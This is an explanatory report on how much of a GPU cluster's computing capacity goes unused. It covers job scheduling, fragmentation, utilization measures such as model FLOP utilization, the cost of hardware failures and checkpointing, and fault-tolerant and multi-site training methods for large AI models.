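A chip with enough power and cooling can still sit idle while it waits for a job, data or a repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for more than 40% of their chips' peak speed in training. Recent training figures range from 18% to about 45%, and figures for chips that serve users are often far lower. Better software can recover some of the unused capacity by choosing where and when jobs run and by limiting the damage from failures.

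### What a cluster scheduler does

A cluster is a group of servers on a shared network, and its scheduler is the program that decides which jobs run on which servers, and when. A user submits a job and states how many chips it needs. The scheduler then queues jobs by priority, waiting time and often how much of the cluster each team has already used. An urgent job may take chips from a less urgent one that is already running. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026 by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, describes a scheduler that gives research projects time budgets and lets jobs take turns on the same GPUs.

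A training job usually needs all its chips at once. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 free GPUs and two jobs need 600 each. If the scheduler handed them out one by one, each job might get 500 and wait forever for the other to finish. Schedulers avoid this with gang scheduling, which starts a job only when all its parts can start together. But chips sit idle while the scheduler collects enough of them for a large job, unless it can run short jobs on them in the meantime.

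The scheduler also has to put the parts of a job near each other. Links between racks are much slower than links within a rack, and traffic between distant racks can be slowed by congestion. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect at Alibaba, where GPUs under the same network switch had 27% more bandwidth for combining their results than GPUs under different switches.

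Slurm, an open-source scheduler that began in supercomputing, is a common choice for large training runs. Kubernetes, which began at Google, manages all kinds of software and is more common for serving models. Operators who use Kubernetes for AI usually add a queueing program such as Kueue. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) explains that Kueue decides whether a job starts and the standard Kubernetes scheduler decides where it runs. Run:ai, a company Nvidia bought in 2024, sells software that adds gang scheduling, team quotas and GPU sharing to Kubernetes. Nvidia's Dynamo instead divides users' requests among GPUs that are already running a model.

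### Free chips that no job can use

A cluster can have enough free chips for a job and still be unable to start it, a problem engineers call fragmentation. If each of 100 eight-GPU servers has two GPUs free, the cluster has 200 idle GPUs but cannot start a job that needs one whole server.

*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) shows the effect by replaying a real job log through several schedulers. For 90 minutes, jobs that needed more than 30 empty servers waited at the head of the queue. The cluster had more than enough idle GPUs in total, but most were on partly occupied servers, and only 20 to 30 servers were empty. Between 10% and 20% of the GPUs were idle throughout. The paper's own scheduler, which moves small jobs to clear whole servers, reduced the blockage to about ten minutes.

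Li and colleagues found other causes in six months of records from Alibaba's fleet. Some GPUs were idle because their servers had run out of CPU cores, and others because they were under the wrong network switch. The cluster had room for 32 jobs of 128 H20 chips each if the chips could be anywhere, but only 17 if each job had to stay under one switch. For A100s, the number fell from eight to none. A scheduler therefore often has to choose between starting a job on scattered chips, where it runs more slowly, and leaving chips idle until it can place the job on chips that are close together.

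Alibaba regularly moves jobs to empty whole servers. In a replay of two months of records, this cut the number of partly occupied servers by a fifth. Alibaba recovers more capacity by running low-priority jobs. Owners of important services reserve extra GPUs for busy hours and breakdowns, and high-priority jobs together held only 68% of the fleet. Alibaba offers the remaining GPUs at a discount to users who accept interruptions, which raises the total to 93%.

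### Allocated, active and productive

That 93% is the share of chips allocated to jobs, whether or not the jobs are using them. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports a similar measure for its research cluster, where jobs held 77.7% of the available GPU-hours, or 73.5% when hardware that was down is included. The page warns that Slurm records which job has a GPU but not whether the GPU is busy.

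A more demanding measure is activity, the share of time a GPU's processing units (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs) have work. Median activity for online serving at Alibaba was 6%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half the jobs on a research cluster averaged less than 5%. Zhang and Liao cite a survey by Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, that found average GPU utilization of 5% across more than 23,000 Kubernetes clusters.

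Some jobs hold chips without ever starting. Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of the execution records in Alibaba's log never became ready to compute, even though their servers had enough GPUs. The figure counts records rather than GPU-hours, so it does not mean that half of Alibaba's capacity was wasted. About 80% of the records were for offline inference, and most were short. About 92% of training records did become ready. In a simulation, Zhang and Liao predicted which jobs would fail to start and moved them down the queue, which cut the share of GPUs those jobs held from 44% to 27%.

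The strictest measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which compares the arithmetic a model needs with the most the chip could do:

**MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second**

In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that training model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% they considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, and some reported it wrongly. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% because the training software had miscounted the model's operations, while the chips' hardware counters showed 26%.

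Pedersen and colleagues therefore estimate MFU from measurements of the chips. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are working by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum. This method works for any job without changes to its code. NVIDIA (2026) has since introduced a measure called Tensor Flop Utilization for the same purpose.

| Measure | Cluster or job | Result |
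|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Alibaba, all job types | 68% to high-priority jobs, 93% in total |
| Allocated | University of Chicago | 73.5% of installed GPU-hours |
| Active | Alibaba, online serving | Median of 6% |
| Active | Research cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* | Below 5% for half the jobs |
| MFU | Nvidia's internal training jobs | About 20% |
| MFU | Training of the Beam model, late 2026 | 21%, or 18% including slow restarts |
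| MFU | Meta's test on 98,000 H100s | About 45% of 16-bit peak |

The Beam result comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training on B300 chips. Each B300 performed about 470 trillion useful operations a second, or 21% of its 16-bit peak. Meta's H100s each performed about 450 trillion, at more than twice the MFU. The two companies trained different models, so this is not a fair test of the chips. But it shows that a new chip can have twice the peak speed of an older one without a similar gain in training speed. Forecasts that count H100-equivalents by peak speed don't account for this.

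Even a well-run training job stays far below peak performance because chips have to wait for each other. Developers often split a large model's layers among several groups of chips, which work like an assembly line. The last group is idle at the start of each batch and the first group at the end. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that this wastes 15% to 25% of the time with four groups. Exchanging data takes another 10% to 15% with one common method on 64 GPUs. Larger models need more splitting, so MFU tends to fall as they grow.

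### What failures cost

In ordinary synchronized training, one broken chip stops the whole job. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per chip every 5.8 years, which would be excellent reliability for a single machine. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

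Developers limit the loss by saving checkpoints, copies of the model and everything else they need to resume training. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. If a job stops for *s* seconds to save, saves every *T* seconds and fails every *F* seconds, it loses a share *s*/*T* to saving and, on average, *T*/2*F* to repeated work. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

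**best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)**

If saving a job's progress takes 30 seconds and failures come half an hour apart, the best interval between saves is about 5.5 minutes. Saving then takes 9% of the time and repeating lost work takes another 9%, so the job loses about 18% of its time, not counting restarts.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a training run at Meta takes up to ten minutes at that scale. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds normally. At Llama 3's failure rate, ten-minute restarts would take up a third of the cluster's time.

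Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. This may be too pessimistic. Their recent job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, down from 3.8 for Llama 3. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight per server would have a failure about every 50 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training.

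Smaller clusters already stay busy. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. By comparison, Nvidia budgets a tenth of the power at a 100-megawatt site for failures, restarts and saving progress.

### Keeping the job running

Asynchronous checkpoints remove most of the time GPUs spend waiting for a save. The GPUs copy their data to the server's ordinary memory, then resume work while the server writes the copy to storage. If the pause lasts one second and the writing takes 30, the job can save once a minute. With a failure every half hour, pauses and repeated work would take up about 5% of the time instead of 18%. Keeping spare servers running also shortens restarts, since finding replacements can take up to five minutes at Meta.

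Meta's new method lets most of the GPUs in a cluster keep working after a failure. It divides the cluster into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. The replicas process different data and combine their results after every step. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out for repair while the others keep training. The repaired replica copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next combined update, so it matches the others by the end of that step.

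The engineers tested this once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s. They shut down one replica and later brought it back, and the whole job stalled for about three minutes in total. They traced 90 seconds of that to a software bug and a program that smooths power demand, and say they have found fixes for both. The table uses their formula to compare the methods at different failure rates, but leaves out the work a job has to repeat after a full restart.

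| Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Full ten-minute restart | Replicas, three-minute stall | Replicas, 90-second stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's estimate) | 44% | 80% | 88% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 88% | 93% |
| 50 minutes (rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job) | 80% | 93% | 96% |

All these percentages are calculated, because Meta has not published results from a long run of this kind. It also tested the effect on model quality on only 256 GPUs, where even frequent failures made no visible difference by the end.

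*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several groups of servers process the same data, so that the job loses nothing when one group fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this method finished training in 40% to 50% less time than older forms of duplication. But it still needs two to three times the normal amount of computation, so Meta's method is more efficient at every failure rate in the table.

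### Training across several sites

Meta's test used four buildings. Signals took 30 times as long to travel between buildings as within a rack, so the engineers kept each replica of the model inside one building and sent only the combined updates between buildings. The same arrangement can work between cities.

Distance itself is a minor problem, because light takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre, while one of Meta's training steps takes 20 seconds. The capacity of the connection matters more. If two sites train a model with two trillion parameters and use two bytes for each number in the update, each has to send the other four terabytes per step. Over 20 seconds, that is 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. A single pair of modern fibres can carry tens of terabits a second, so a company that owns or leases dedicated lines can send this much data, but one that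 relies on ordinary internet connections cannot.

Several companies have trained models across multiple sites or prepared to. Google DeepMind has done so across multiple campuses, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same job.

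#### Communicating less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, makes do with much slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

**shared update = average over sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)**

A second optimization step applies this update to the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step reduces total traffic a hundredfold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, which also lowers peak traffic.

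In both versions, a slow or broken site still delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes this weakness. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. The method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

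The researchers simulated random failures and measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. After a failure, the "elastic" method in the table pauses the whole job while shrinking it to the remaining chips, then continues.

| Simulated chips | Full stop after each failure | Elastic | Decoupled, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
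| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

These results assume that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have failures about as often as one of 200,000 does in the simulation. The elastic method would reach about 85%, which would make it workable too. The advantage of decoupling would be much smaller than in the table.

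The researchers simulated the failures but trained real models, and decoupling did not noticeably reduce the models' quality. With failures at the rate of 1.2 million chips, a five-billion-parameter model trained with decoupling averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for the elastic method. On image tests it averaged 58.6, compared with 59.4. The largest model had nine billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the several trillion in Meta's test.

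Others have used methods of this kind on larger models or over greater distances. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, using servers on three continents. It reported that its GPUs spent 83% of their time computing when training spanned all three. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a model with more than 100 billion parameters over slow links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow and sometimes beat ordinary training.

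Nobody has published a measurement of how much computation dividing a training run among several sites adds for a frontier model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) used a simulator to estimate that it adds very little, unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. This is plausible for a company with a handful of large sites, but a simulation does not replace a full-scale test.

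#### Whether one giant site is still necessary

Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. Four sites the size of New Carlisle, which already has about 1 GW of IT power, could supply the low end of that range. Splitting the run across sites linked by dedicated fibre would probably slow it by only a few percent, and the developer could connect each site wherever a grid had spare capacity. Multi-site training therefore removes most of the technical need for a single multi-gigawatt site.

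When training is split across sites, each site needs enough power and chips for at least one copy of the model, which limits how small a site can be. In Meta's test, a copy took 8,192 GPUs. Adding copies also means processing more data between updates, and beyond some point the extra data improves each update very little. Companies still plan several multi-gigawatt sites, probably because one large campus is simpler to run and can switch its chips between any kinds of work.

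Decoupled training could also use power that is available for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run in which extra chips came and went. When the number of groups rose from four to 16 for part of the run, training took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for the ordinary method. A developer could add a site at night and release it when the local grid is under strain, but the chips there would stand idle for the rest of the day unless they had other work.

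### Serving and reinforcement learning

Serving a model is much easier to spread across sites than training one. Once a copy of the model fits on one rack or server, it can answer users without exchanging data with other copies. If a copy fails, the operator sends its users to another. An operator can therefore serve a popular model from dozens of medium-sized sites, and the main coordination problem is deciding where to send each request.

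Within a cluster, Dynamo and similar programs try to send a user's next message to a GPU that still holds the earlier conversation in memory, so that the GPU does not have to process it again. Where prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, the programs can also move GPUs between the two as demand shifts. Li and colleagues report that the number of GPUs at Alibaba serving models with prefill and decode separated grew from about 1,000 to 3,800 in six months.

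The harder problem is uneven demand. A company that offers many models has to keep each one ready, even if hardly anyone is using it. Alibaba's Aegaeon system lets several models share a GPU and can switch between them after each token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba says new pooling system cut Nvidia GPU use by 82 percent*, it also raised useful output by up to nine times over older sharing systems. Savings this large are possible only for models with few or irregular users. A heavily used model already keeps its GPUs busy, and the biggest models leave no memory for a second model.

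Software could recover less idle capacity than Alibaba's 6% activity in online serving suggests, because much of that capacity is kept free so that users get quick answers at the busiest time of day. Filling it with other work risks slowing those answers, and Li and colleagues found that current methods of sharing a GPU do not isolate jobs from each other well enough.

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips runs the model to produce attempts at a task, and another uses the scored attempts to improve the model. The attempts are mostly text, so remote sites can produce them and send them back over ordinary connections. The training chips have to send new parameters to those sites from time to time. For a trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter, each transfer takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line.

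The two groups can still delay each other. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the trainer's speed depends on how quickly finished attempts arrive. If the trainer waits for the slowest attempt, its chips sit idle, but if it doesn't wait, it trains partly on attempts from an older version of the model. Failures are easier to contain than in ordinary training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that restarts only the part that failed and keeps unfinished attempts.

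### A ceiling or a tax

If training stops completely after every failure and each restart takes a fixed time, adding GPUs increases output only until restarts take up half the job's time. Beyond that point, adding more reduces output. With ten-minute restarts, the limit is about 90,000 GPUs at the failure rate Meta expects, and about 250,000 at the rate of its 32,000-GPU job. The largest sites are already in or above this range.

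Fault-tolerant methods let clusters keep growing despite failures, with some loss of output. In Google's simulation, 1.2 million chips using decoupled training do as much work as 1.06 million perfect ones, even at a very high failure rate. Faster chips also help because a training run needs fewer of them, and failures depend more on the number of parts than on their speed. Nvidia's reference run for a ten-trillion-parameter model would need about 16,500 Rubin GPUs, almost the same number that Meta used for Llama 3. If Rubin racks are as reliable as Meta's hardware was, failures would cause no more trouble than they did for Llama 3.

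Very large runs are also only part of the demand. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's power in 2025. Experiments and inference are mostly smaller jobs, which lose capacity to fragmentation and idle reservations but not to failures that stop 100,000 chips at once. These losses need not grow with the number of sites, so they do not stop total computing capacity from growing.

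Large clusters still lose much of their computing capacity, and recovering some of it would be worth a lot of money. Raising the share of time a large run spends on useful work from 80% to 95% would increase its output by 19%, equal to a little over two months of growth at the recent 2.5-fold yearly pace. Raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing speed that a run uses, from 20% to 40% would double output, equal to nine months of growth. The larger gain is less certain because memory and network speed limit MFU as much as software does.
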